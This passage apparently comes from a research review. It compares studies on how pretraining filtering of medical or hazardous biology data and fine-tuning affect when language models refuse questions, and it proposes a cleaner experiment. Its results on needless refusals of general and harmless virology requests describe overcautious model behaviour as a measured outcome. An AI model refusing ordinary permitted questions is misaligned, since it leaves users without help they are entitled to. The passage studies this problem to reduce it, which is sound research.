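Rathi and Radford found that a model could learn to refuse medical questions more readily after they had removed medical tokens from its training. Lee and colleagues, who developed Token Inoculation, found that refusals became more selective as models retained more hazardous knowledge. These results appear to conflict, but the two teams tested different things:

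| | Rathi and Radford | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Whether pretraining included medicine | How many hazardous answers in fine-tuning were correct |
| Questions to refuse | Common health questions | Hazardous biology questions |
| Questions to answer | General requests unrelated to medicine | Ordinary virology questions |
| Main result | Token removal doubled the refusal rate on health questions | More retained knowledge went with fewer needless refusals |

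Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions and respond normally to everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it did not refuse other requests noticeably more often. The model trained with masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

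They suggest that after token removal, a model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it has not. This may also explain the problem with document filtering, which would leave some medical words in the documents it kept. Toxicity is different because abusive comments use many of the same words as harmless ones. Their finding is therefore compatible with earlier evidence that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity.

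But telling medicine apart from everything else is fairly easy. When Rathi and Radford trained probes to distinguish papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. A filtered model could learn to refuse all medical questions but might struggle to refuse only the dangerous ones. Lee and colleagues studied that harder problem, using harmless virology questions that share much of their vocabulary with the dangerous ones.

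However, they did not compare their models with one trained on filtered data. All their models had learned hazardous biology in pretraining before the researchers varied the fine-tuning answers. Their result suggests that more accurate knowledge can help a model that already knows the subject. It doesn't show that a model without the hazardous knowledge would refuse less selectively, especially if it had learned plenty of ordinary virology.

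A model can also refuse a question because it does not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes this from refusing because an answer could cause harm. In its experiments, teaching safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy, while the reverse order preserved both. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, but the filtered model may have learned to do so partly by detecting unfamiliar words, which would be closer to a knowledge refusal than a safety refusal.

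Researchers could test this directly by pretraining two models, one on the full data and one on the same data with only the hazardous details removed, keeping ordinary virology in both. They could then train both models on the same refusals and compare how often each refuses hazardous questions and harmless ones from the same field. They should also check the answers the models give when they fail to refuse a hazardous question, because a missed refusal matters less when the model can give little dangerous detail.
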